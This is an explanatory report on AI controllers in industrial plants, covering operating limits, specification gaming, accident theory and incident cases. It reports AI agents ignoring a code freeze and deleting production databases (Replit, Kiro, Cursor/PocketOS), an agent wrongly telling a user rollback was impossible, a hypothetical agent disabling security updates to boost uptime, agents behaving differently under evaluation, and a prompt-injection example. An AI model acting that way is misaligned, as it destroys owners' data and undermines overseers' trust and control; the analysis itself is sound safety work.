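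The operational design domain mostly describes external conditions that the vehicle cannot change, and some of these, such as snow, can take it outside the domain. An operating envelope describes plant states that the controller changes all the time, such as a tank's level, which a bad setpoint can push out of range. A plant needs both kinds of description, because a burst main or a large fire could make the AI system's demand forecasts worthless while the tank's level stayed between 2 and 3.8 metres.

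NIST uses the confusing term "operating envelope specification" for a structured description of the environment in which a vehicle drives. Its *Operating Envelope Specification for Assessing Automated Vehicle Performance* (2022) explains that the purpose is to measure that environment, whereas the operational design domain states what the designers intended. The standards body ASAM likewise models a "current operational domain" separately from the design domain. The distinction is also useful in a plant, because a list of conditions gives no protection unless an instrument or person checks whether they currently hold.

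### A pump told to save energy

Suppose a pump circulates cooling water around a closed loop in a factory. At full speed it produces a head of 50 metres, which means enough pressure to support a column of water that high. The machines on the loop need a head of at least 35 metres, but nobody has written this down because the pump has always run at full speed. The owner connects an AI controller, tells it to minimise energy use and lets it run the pump at 80% to 100% of full speed.

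The effect of slowing the pump follows from the affinity laws, which the US Department of Energy sets out in Industrial Technologies Program's *Pumping Systems Tip Sheet #11* (2007). If N is the speed, Q the flow, H the head and P the power, then

Q₂/Q₁ = N₂/N₁

H₂/H₁ = (N₂/N₁)²

P₂/P₁ = (N₂/N₁)³

At 80% speed, the flow is 80% of its former value, the head is 0.8² = 64% and the power is 0.8³ = 51.2%. The controller therefore sets the speed to 80%, which saves almost half the energy, meets its goal and stays within all its limits. But the head falls from 50 metres to 32, three metres less than the machines need, and they start to overheat.

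With the 35-metre limit in place, the lowest acceptable speed would be √(35/50) = 83.7%, and the power would be 0.837³, or about 59%. The owner could have safely saved 41% of the energy. Leaving out the limit raised the saving only slightly, to 49%, and made operation unsafe.

Without the minimum speed, the result would have been worse, since a pump uses least energy when it is off. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) includes this case among the tasks for a simulated cooling plant. In the easiest task, the controller chooses how many chillers to run to save power, with no limit on temperature, and the best policy is to run none. If the rules require one or two chillers, the best policy is to run one. Once the rules also limit the temperature of the chilled water, the best policy is to run one or two, depending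 on the weather. The researchers deliberately designed the tasks this way as a series of exercises, so nothing had gone wrong. But the goal of saving power was the same throughout, and only the limits changed the best policy from switching everything off to running the plant sensibly.

The pump calculation assumes that all the head goes into overcoming friction. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's tip sheet *Variable Speed Pumping* (2014), this is true of a closed loop, but the affinity laws alone give inaccurate results for a pump that lifts water to a higher tank. That pump also has to overcome static head, the difference in height, which doesn't fall with the flow. For example, a pump that can reach 60 metres at full speed with no flow can reach only 38.4 metres at 80% speed, so it can't deliver water to a tank 40 metres up. A minimum speed that only reduces pressure in one plant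 could therefore cut off the supply in another.

With the 35-metre limit added, the controller will keep the head at exactly 35 metres, because every metre above that uses more energy. A human operator would probably have kept some margin without being told. If the sensor reads two metres too high, the true head will be 33 metres, so the written limit has to include a margin for measurement error.

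Saving energy also conflicts with maintaining minimum pressure in a less artificial setting. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of controlling the pumps in a simulated water network with 97 nodes. Pressure was supposed to stay between 20 and 100 pounds per square inch (psi). It fell below the minimum at rates of 15% to 20% under the machine-learning controllers, compared with 3% under simple fixed rules. But the fixed rules exceeded the maximum at a rate of 93% and used at least ten times as much energy. The learned controllers' training included both pressure limits only as penalties to weigh against other objectives.

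### Specification gaming

The pump controller's solution is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A controller can do this without the cunning the term suggests, just by searching for the best score under rules that allow a bad solution.

The May 2026 guide from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates to avoid reboots. This would improve uptime but make the system easier to attack. The goal is an ordinary one, and elsewhere the guide uses "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a measurable goal for an agent.

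Keeping a server running doesn't normally require permission to turn off its updates, so the owner could block that shortcut by removing the permission. The pump controller, however, needs permission to slow the pump to do its job, so only a better specification would help.

The agencies recommend clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. Such rules block only the shortcuts that someone anticipated. For example, an agent forbidden to disable updates could still postpone them every night. It may be better to change the goal, for example by not counting planned reboots as downtime, so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding them.

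### How a limit can fail although it exists

The pump's specification lacked a limit altogether. Other specifications contain the necessary limit in a form that doesn't work.

Ambiguity is one reason. An operator who knows the machines can interpret "keep the pressure adequate", but a controller needs a number, a unit and a place of measurement. When Luo and colleagues checked the data from their first site, they found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. Such a mismatch can disable a limit without any error message. If the limit is 45 degrees Fahrenheit (about 7 degrees Celsius) and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 12 degrees Celsius passes the check because 12 is less than 45.

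An operating limit that was once right can go out of date. Chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up in their heat exchangers, and recover it at once when someone cleans them. CISA and its partners warn in the December 2025 guide that changes to a production process can also make an AI model less accurate. The US chemical safety rule requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current, and to assess the safety effects of a change in technology or equipment before making it. An owner who applied the same practice to AI systems would review the specification whenever the plant or the model changed.

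Limits can also conflict with each other or with the advice an agent is given. In the cooling experiments, the controller sometimes produced no action because the constraints, some of which used values the facility manager had picked, together ruled out every option. The team had to work out with Trane which constraints were necessary. In *Narrow and Deep*, the agent's knowledge of the plant included advice to adjust the chilled-water setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint, but the rules for the run did not allow changes to the chilled water. The agent sent 11 commands to change the chilled-water setpoint, and the safety software refused them all.

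An owner can settle some conflicts between limits in advance by ranking them, which means deciding which limit should give way. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a controller for an Australian university that uses such a ranking. The controller incurs a large penalty for breaking the highest-ranked limit, and lower-ranked limits count only once it has met those above them. However, the penalty is applied during training and does not guarantee that the controller will stay within the limits.

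Sometimes the limit is sound but the measurement is misleading. Luo and colleagues plotted the temperature of the water leaving a chiller against the temperature in the shared pipe it fed. With only one chiller running, the two should have matched, but sensor drift sometimes made them differ. The readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor. A well-calibrated sensor can also mislead if it is in the wrong place. If the 35-metre limit applied to a gauge beside the pump, a half-closed valve further along could leave the last machine short of water while the gauge read 40 metres.

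Finally, an owner may write down a limit that nothing enforces. A penalty in a model's training or a rule in an agent's prompt influences behaviour but doesn't stop a bad command. In *Narrow and Deep*, the safety software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. If the same limits had only been written down, most of those 25 would presumably have reached the equipment.

### The generator assessment

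The December guide's fictional plan to predict generator failures is careful but leaves much unspecified. CISA and its partners wrote it as a business assessment with performance thresholds and safety requirements, not as a full specification, but an owner might well use it as a model for one.

Besides the 30-day warning, it specifies that data collection must not exceed 80% of network bandwidth and that the system must protect the data and log access to it. It defines success as downtime falling by 25%, maintenance costs falling by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rising by 10%.

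Other requirements are vaguer. Failure detection should be "reliable" and erroneous alarms "rare". Suppose the system assesses the generator once a day with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, which might count as "rare". It would raise between three and four false alarms a year. If the generator really fails once every three years, staff would see about 11 false alarms for every true one and might stop responding. Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies tell owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, but this requirement doesn't include that comparison. It also gives no figure for missed failures, although the system is supposed to prevent them.

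Even the bandwidth limit is incomplete, because 80% could mean an hourly average or a one-second peak. A short burst could delay control messages while the hourly average stayed low.

The success metrics have no baseline or time period. A system that never raised an alarm could reduce maintenance costs over one year because nobody would service the generator. It would eventually miss the downtime target, but perhaps only after the owner had declared the project a success.

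The assessment doesn't mention operating modes, data validity or a fallback. A generator vibrates differently during start-up, and a stuck sensor's readings can look like those of a very steady machine. The guide raises some of this in other chapters, where it tells owners to establish safe operating bounds and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It gives no values, which is reasonable in a guide for every industry, but each owner still has to find them.

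### Can a specification be complete?

No owner can list every limit in advance. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but that writing out all the constraints beforehand was very difficult. Hawkins reports the same problem with vehicles, where no published list of driving conditions is guaranteed to be complete and a very detailed description can become too large to use.

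Conventional controllers also run on incomplete rules, but they do only what an engineer programmed. The cooling controller considered up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes, and a search on that scale can find a combination that no operator has tried and no rule forbids. Part of the appeal of agents built on language models is that they can work towards incompletely defined goals. ASD's ACSC and its partners list the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among agents' distinguishing features.

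This is a good argument against relying on a specification alone, but it gives little reason not to write one carefully. In the pump example, any engineer on the site could have supplied the missing limit if someone had asked for the lowest acceptable head. Hazard reviews are designed to raise such questions, and the US chemical safety rule requires employers to update theirs at least every five years. That leaves situations that nobody foresaw, and there are three common ways of dealing with them.

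One option is to set conservative defaults, so that the AI system may do only what the owner has expressly allowed, within tight ranges. But tight limits can also prevent good control. Several times, Luo and colleagues saw the plant's ordinary controller take a sensible action that the constraints did not allow the AI to take. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. Staff who see a limit broken every day without consequences may stop taking it seriously. It isn't always clear which direction is conservative, because too little pressure starves the machines on a loop and too much can burst a pipe.

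Another approach is to stop, or at least hold back, when conditions are unfamiliar. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The cooling controller used a numerical version of this caution. The team trained several neural networks on the same data and treated disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar territory. If μ is the average prediction for an action, σ the spread between the networks and α a chosen weight, the controller kept the action only if

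μ + ασ ≤ u

For example, if the limit u is 9 degrees, the average prediction is 8.2, the spread is 0.5 and α is 2, then the sum is 9.2, so the controller discards the action.

The method fails when the system doesn't detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Several networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor may agree and all be wrong. Language models have a more basic weakness because, according to ASD's ACSC and its partners, developers typically train them to produce answers that resemble what people rate highly, rather than to detect when a question is beyond their knowledge. Stopping also requires a safe state. The town's tank can return to a setpoint of 3 metres, but a chemical reactor halfway through a batch may have no safe state to return to.

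The remaining approach is to learn the limits from data, by treating the states in which the plant has run well as normal and flagging anything else. CISA and its partners expect that safety thresholds in software can shift from fixed setpoints towards detecting anomalies as operators gain experience. But historical data records what operators did, not what would have been safe. It omits both dangerous states that have never occurred and good ones that nobody has tried.

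In the cooling experiments, the ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions were the same throughout the historical data. Models trained on that data often made predictions that didn't depend on the actions. The team eventually trained only on data collected while the AI was in control, because it covered a wider range of actions, even though there was about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller. Trying new actions on a working plant is acceptable only within limits, so the first set of limits can't come from this kind of data, although the data can be used to refine it later. Trane and the facility managers had to help write the first limits for the cooling plants by hand before the live experiments began.

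## Unexpected behaviour and its causes

Unexpected behaviour is an action or outcome that the people responsible for an AI system did not foresee or intend. It may eventually occur even when operating limits are set carefully, because no set of limits covers everything. Before attributing it to excessive permissions or poorly defined limits, an investigator has to find out who was surprised and whether anything broke.

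### Unexpected to whom?

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, describes a test in which a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as instructed. Engineers had designed the aircraft's software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew that the software could make this substitution.

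An action can also break the written specification without surprising anyone. In the cooling experiments, both the AI and the ordinary controller broke some of the tightest limits. Other actions are unexpected even though the specification allows them. The specification for the pump set to save energy allowed 80% speed, but the owner did not expect the machines to overheat.

An investigator has to compare a system's behaviour with what the designer and the operator believed it would do, as well as with the specification. A loose specification forbids so little that the system will rarely violate it, even when its behaviour surprises people. The remedy depends on who was surprised. A surprised operator may only need better training or a clearer screen, but a surprised designer has probably misunderstood the plant and should test the system again.

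### Five kinds of cause

The town's water tank can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind | Example at the tank | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | The level sensor sticks at 2.8 metres, so the PLC keeps filling the tank | Repair, or a second sensor |
| Model error | The AI forecasts low demand on a hot day and lets the tank run down | A better model or better data |
| Model drift | A new housing estate changes demand, and once-good forecasts get steadily worse | Monitoring and retraining |
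| Attack | Someone plants instructions in a document the AI reads, and it sends a harmful setpoint | Security |
| Permitted but unforeseen | To save electricity, the AI holds the tank at 2.5 metres every evening, which is within its limits but too low for fighting a large fire | Narrower permissions or clearer limits |

The official guides make similar distinctions. CISA and its partners list attacks, poor data, drift and unreliable output as separate risks. They also warn that adding AI to an existing OT network "inevitably generates new failure states". ASD's ACSC and its partners distinguish manipulation by an attacker from cases where an agent exploits loopholes or misreads what people want. They add that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major problem.

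One incident can have several of these causes. Suppose drift leads the AI to send a setpoint of five metres to the four-metre tank, and the tank floods because no program checks the range. An incident form with room for only one cause would omit either the drift or the missing limit.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents can happen without anything breaking. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. It distinguishes component failure accidents, in which at least one part fails in this sense, from component interaction accidents, in which every part may meet its requirements and the harm comes from how the parts work together.

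Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was required to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the requirements did not mention this. The software treated these signals as a landing and, according to Leveson and Thomas, switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Making the software more reliable would not have prevented this, because it was following its requirements.

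Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, has to keep a process within constraints. It relies on its own model of the process's state, which it updates using feedback. An accident can happen because a constraint is missing or the model is wrong.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson applies this account to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a shutdown to replace the catalyst, and were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

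The two did react, and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The closure was designed to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The plant's control system was configured for normal running, so it gave the operators little help during the start-up and did not stop the process.

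The control system at Moerdijk did not use AI, but it had two gaps that an AI system's specification can also have: a missing operating mode and an outdated assumption. The energy-saving pump controller created a hazard while operating exactly as its developers had trained it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, apply Leveson's method to AI and point out that this can happen.

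The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects the others. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic, because designers can often simplify a system and loosen its connections. CISA and its partners, however, associate AI with greater complexity and tighter coupling, and warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Leveson also expects AI in process control to make operators' work harder, though she gives no data.

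Leveson's account is harder to apply to a learned model than to a landing-leg sensor, which has written requirements, because nobody can write down the correct output of a language model for every input. Under her definition, a part with no requirements, stated or assumed, cannot fail. Whether a bad setpoint counts as a model's failure or as an interaction between working parts may therefore depend on how much the owner wrote down beforehand.

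### The causal argument

The claim that broad permissions and loose limits cause harm rests on three premises:

1. An AI system sometimes proposes harmful actions.
2. A proposed action does harm only if the system's permissions and limits allow it and no later safeguard stops it.
3. Broad permissions and loose limits allow a larger share of harmful proposals.

It follows that, other things being equal, broad permissions and loose limits raise the rate of harm.

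Few people would dispute the first premise. CISA and its partners think that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The second is close to true by definition, but it leaves out two ways harm can happen. An operator may follow bad advice from a system that has no permission to act, and a system may do harm by failing to act. The third holds only if the extra permissions allow harmful actions. Removing an assistant's permission to read 50 harmless data tags would not make the plant noticeably safer.

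Other things being equal, narrowing an AI system's access should reduce accidents. But an owner who narrows access and then dismisses the operator who used to check the system may end up with more accidents.

Excess permissions usually enable harm without triggering it. A maintenance assistant with an engineer's account can load new control logic, but does so only if a mistake, a vague request or an attacker leads it to. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly write that lapses in managing privileges can change the impact of a buggy agent "from minor to catastrophic".

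A poor specification can also prompt harmful behaviour. The pump controller had no bug, and nobody attacked it. It proposed the harmful speed because its goal was to minimise energy use, and there was no pressure limit to block that speed. The distinction between what prompts an action and what allows it isn't perfect, since an agent may also pick a needlessly powerful tool just because it is available, as some did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

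### A simple model of expected harm

The argument can be written as a formula:

expected harmful events per year = N × p × a × d

N is the number of actions the AI proposes in a year, and p is the share that would be harmful. Of the harmful actions, a is the share that permissions and limits allow, and d is the share of the allowed ones that get past later safeguards, such as an alarm or an operator.

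Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions a year, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and later safeguards miss a tenth of the harmful actions that reach them. If the system may do anything, a is 1 and the expected number of harmful events is

10,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 a year

If the owner narrows the permissions and limits until they allow only 5% of the harmful actions, the number falls to

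10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year

or one event every 20 years. If events occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year falls from about 63% to about 5%.

Making the model 20 times less error-prone would have the same effect, but a plant owner can rarely do that and would struggle to confirm it. After watching 3,000 actions without a harmful one, the owner could be 95% confident only that p, the probability that an action is harmful, was below about 0.001. The owner can, however, read the permissions and limits from a configuration file and change them in an afternoon.

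A badly chosen goal can undo much of the gain from narrow access. If it raises p from 0.001 to 0.01, the narrow-access system causes 0.5 events a year instead of 0.05. For the pump, p would be close to 1, because the controller chooses the harmful speed every time.

The formula counts events without weighting them by severity, although one faulty download of control logic could do more damage than many bad setpoints. A fuller version would count events separately for each type of action and multiply each count by the likely damage per event.

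### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the four factors gives the right answer only if each share stays the same when another changes. Leveson and Thomas object to this practice in safety engineering generally. Combining probabilities along a chain of events assumes that the events are random and independent of all but their immediate neighbours, which isn't true of how software and people behave.

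Blocking harmful actions one by one works particularly badly with an optimiser. Suppose there are 20 harmful ways to save energy in a plant, all equally profitable, and the owner blocks 19 of them. A system that made mistakes at random would hit the unblocked one in 20 cases. An optimiser that searches for the lowest energy use will find it and propose it every time, so blocking the other 19 has not made a harmful proposal any less likely. An attacker who knows the limits would deliberately choose the unblocked method too.

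Real systems probably fall somewhere between making random mistakes and searching hard for shortcuts. A language model that confuses two tags makes something like a random mistake, and narrow permissions should block most of these. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may find loopholes and may take extreme actions when nothing clearly enforces the boundaries. If a system searches hard, its owner has to rule out the whole class of shortcuts, for example by enforcing a minimum pressure, rather than block them one by one.

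Limits and later safeguards can also fail together. If a sensor reads half a metre too low, the program that checks the AI's commands may allow an action that overfills the tank. An alarm that uses the same sensor will not sound either, so d is close to 1 for exactly the actions that got past the limits. Safeguards that start out independent may not stay so. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI coding agents inside the companies that develop them and concludes that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards.

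The number of actions also affects how well the safeguards work. Ten thousand actions a year is about 27 a day, which one operator might check properly. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 actions a year, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon start approving them without reading them.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to estimate step-by-step probabilities for serious loss of control over AI because they found no accepted way to divide it into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of how prone models are to such behaviour. A plant owner can estimate these probabilities more easily, because a log can show how many commands the AI sent and how many the limits blocked. Even so, the formula is more useful for showing which step a precaution affects than for predicting accidents.

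### Four objections

An accident can have several causes. If an AI sends a setpoint of five metres to a four-metre tank, the model's error is one cause and its permission to send that value is another. Some may object that citing permissions shifts the blame from the AI's developer to the plant owner. But *Engineering a Safer World* argues that the choice of one "root cause" is arbitrary, and shows how it can leave a hazard in place. In 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and tried only to stop handlers from forcing it. In 1974, the door of another DC-10 opened near Paris and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard from all DC-10s only after this second accident.

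The objection also can't explain the pump's behaviour, because the controller made no error. But it is fair to warn that if a model is wrong so often that only its limits keep the plant running, the owner should replace the model.

Granting an AI a permission can be a cause of an accident, and not just a background condition like the oxygen in a house fire. Householders can't remove oxygen from their homes, but someone at the plant chose to grant the permission and could have decided otherwise. The comparison with oxygen is especially weak for excess permissions, because the task didn't need them. It works better for a permission the AI must have, such as the right to adjust steam pressure in a factory with one boiler. Calling that right the cause of an accident gives the owner little to act on, so it is more useful to point to the lack of a defined pressure range.

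How investigators classify a cause can affect whether the fault gets fixed. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the distinction between "direct" and "contributory" causes has no better basis than the choice of a root cause. The book describes incidents involving the Airbus A300's flight control computers. Because nobody had labelled the computers a cause of these incidents, the fix was recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines put it off. In 1994, one of the airline's A300s crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people.

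There is some reason to think that more capable models need fewer limits. A better model should make fewer mistakes, and Yang and colleagues found that needless use of powerful tools varied widely between models. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend starting with little access and autonomy, and widening both in phases.

But owners tend to give a better model more work. If p falls to a tenth and N rises tenfold, the expected number of events stays the same. A more capable model may also be better at finding the gaps that remain. General capability also doesn't supply local facts, such as the 35 metres of head that the machines on a particular loop need, so the model has to look them up or request them. Carlucci and colleagues set the opposite rule, that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The two positions are compatible if owners widen access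 on evidence from the same task in the same plant, rather than because a newer model scores higher on a general test. Even that evidence needs some care, because agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, according to ASD's ACSC and its partners.

Tight limits can themselves cause harm, as accidents have shown. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, until it detected a landing. Detection required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. Leveson and Thomas explain that the runway was very wet and the wheels slid on the water. The pilots could not override the software, and the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and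 caught fire.

At Moerdijk, too, a working protection system blocked a necessary release of gas from the reactor. Extra safety equipment can also start an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

An owner can add this kind of harm to the calculation. Suppose that four times a year the AI has to do something unusual to prevent an accident, that the limits block it in half of those cases, and that in 10% of the blocked cases no operator or other system steps in. The limits then cause 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful events a year, well below the 0.95 that they prevent in the earlier example. If that share rises to 60%, they cause 1.2 a year, which is more than they prevent.

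The case for tight limits therefore depends on another person or system being able to act when the AI system cannot. The A320's software stopped the pilots themselves from acting, whereas a limit on an AI system need not apply to the operator or to the safety instrumented system. Even then, some safety requirements conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an evacuation. Designers have to decide in advance how to distinguish the two situations, and giving the door controller more freedom would not resolve the conflict.

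### The counterfactual test

Excessive permissions or poorly defined operating limits were a cause of a particular incident if narrower access or a clearer limit would have prevented it without changing the model.

The alternative has to be realistic. It must leave the AI able to do its job. Otherwise the answer is always yes, because disconnecting the system would have prevented anything it did. It must also be something the owner could reasonably have chosen beforehand. Almost any missing limit looks obvious after an accident, so it helps to ask whether a competent hazard review would have raised it.

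A clearer limit, the minimum head of 35 metres, would have prevented the energy-saving pump's unexpected behaviour. If the maintenance assistant had used its engineer's account to load faulty logic, a read-only login for plant data would have prevented it. If an operator enters a false value that an AI recommended, narrower access for the AI would not prevent the error, though a limit in the PLC might still catch it. When the tank's only level sensor sticks, the AI's permissions are not a cause under this test.

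The same model can behave differently when its permissions or limits change. If one route is blocked, an agent may try another, and a clearer goal changes what it proposes from the start. Where possible, an investigator should therefore rerun the case in a simulation with the changed permissions or limits. Just removing the harmful command from the log assumes that the agent would have tried nothing else.

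Preventing one accident may not prevent a similar one later. In 1984, a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government both blamed the worker who had washed out some pipes without inserting the safety disk that should have kept water out of a chemical tank. With the disk in place, the leak would not have happened that night. But the plant had turned off the tank's refrigeration to save money, its gauges were unreliable, and several of its protection systems were out of service or too small. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that something else would have set off an accident sooner or later. Similarly, if an AI agent causes damage through a permission it doesn't need, and ten other agents at the plant have the same unneeded permission, removing it from the first agent alone would have prevented that incident but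 would leave the plant almost as exposed as before.

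## Incidents: what broad access and missing limits did in practice

The counterfactual test requires a detailed account of a real incident, and few such accounts of AI systems in plants are public. Several reports from 2026 that sound like cases of AI disrupting a power grid or a waterworks are about something else.

The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling units that malfunctioned or wore out early. The AI's computing work drew power so unevenly that it damaged this equipment, which the AI was not controlling. Any other load with the same swings might have caused the same damage.

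WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that intruders at a Mexican water utility used AI models to look for a route from the office network to the control systems. This was an attack rather than a malfunction, and it failed. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the intruders compromised any operational systems.

*Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (IT Brief Australia, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a misconfigured AI system could shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner cited no real case of this in February 2026, so it probably knew of none.

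### Why so few plant cases are public

The simplest explanation is that few plants let AI write to their controls, so it has had few chances to go wrong there. But small upsets and near misses could also go unrecorded, because accident-reporting rules generally require a report only after consequences such as an injury, a chemical release or a loss of supply. If an AI system sends a bad setpoint to a town's water tank and an operator corrects it ten minutes later, the owner usually has nothing to report. If the tank overflows, the report may describe the valve and the water level without mentioning the software that chose the setpoint.

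Owners also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, because details of a control system can help an attacker and an embarrassing story can worry customers. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes the same reluctance in office computing, where an organisation may quietly reverse an AI agent's change if it did no visible damage. Halamish and Tokarev work for the security company Cyera, which benefits if people believe the problem is larger than it looks, but their explanation is plausible.

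One of the larger counts of AI incidents drew on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records were sorted with a language model and the results reviewed by hand, which identified 188 incidents in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation without any attacker. The largest group was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases. Another 30 disrupted services or physical operations. The examples given for these are cloud outages, stalled robotaxis and bad navigation, and none involves an industrial plant.

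These figures are rough. The study's categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, perhaps because it counts some incidents twice. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Growing press interest could explain part of the rise. The study puts 59 incidents in a category for poor access control and bypassed safeguards, but that number doesn't measure how often access was a cause, because many of the deletions also depended on broad access.

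### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

The best-documented AI cases come from software companies. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent in a 12-day project. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent still deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

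The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. When asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This statement is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match the process that led to the action.

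The agent was working on development but could also write to the production database. The freeze was only an instruction, so nothing stopped the agent from ignoring it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and said the company would investigate.

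There was no official finding, so the evidence is mainly statements by the customer and the company, which agree on the main point. The case easily passes the counterfactual test. With separate databases, the same model could have made the same mistake and destroyed only test data. The agent could still have done its development work, and separating test data from live data was ordinary practice long before AI agents.

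### Kiro: the dispute over an AWS outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

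Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said that no customers had contacted it about the disruption.

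The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. The newspaper reported at least two outages involving AI tools, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore denied only that the second event affected AWS. Outsiders can't settle the remaining questions because Amazon never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

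The two accounts differ less about access than the dispute suggests. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

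Amazon's defence, "user error, not AI error", supports the claim that broad access causes harm. If the role was misconfigured, a correctly configured one would presumably have blocked the deletion, so the case passes the counterfactual test on Amazon's own account. But the outage probably needed both user error and AI error, which Amazon treats as alternatives. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose the deletion, and an engineer with the same role might have chosen a less drastic repair.

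A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of them had involved AI tools, and that it was caused by a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. The deletion may have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Either way, a database based on the final document would contain no AI incident.

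### PocketOS: an access token on the user's machine

The clearest case of excess permissions is a deletion at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database.

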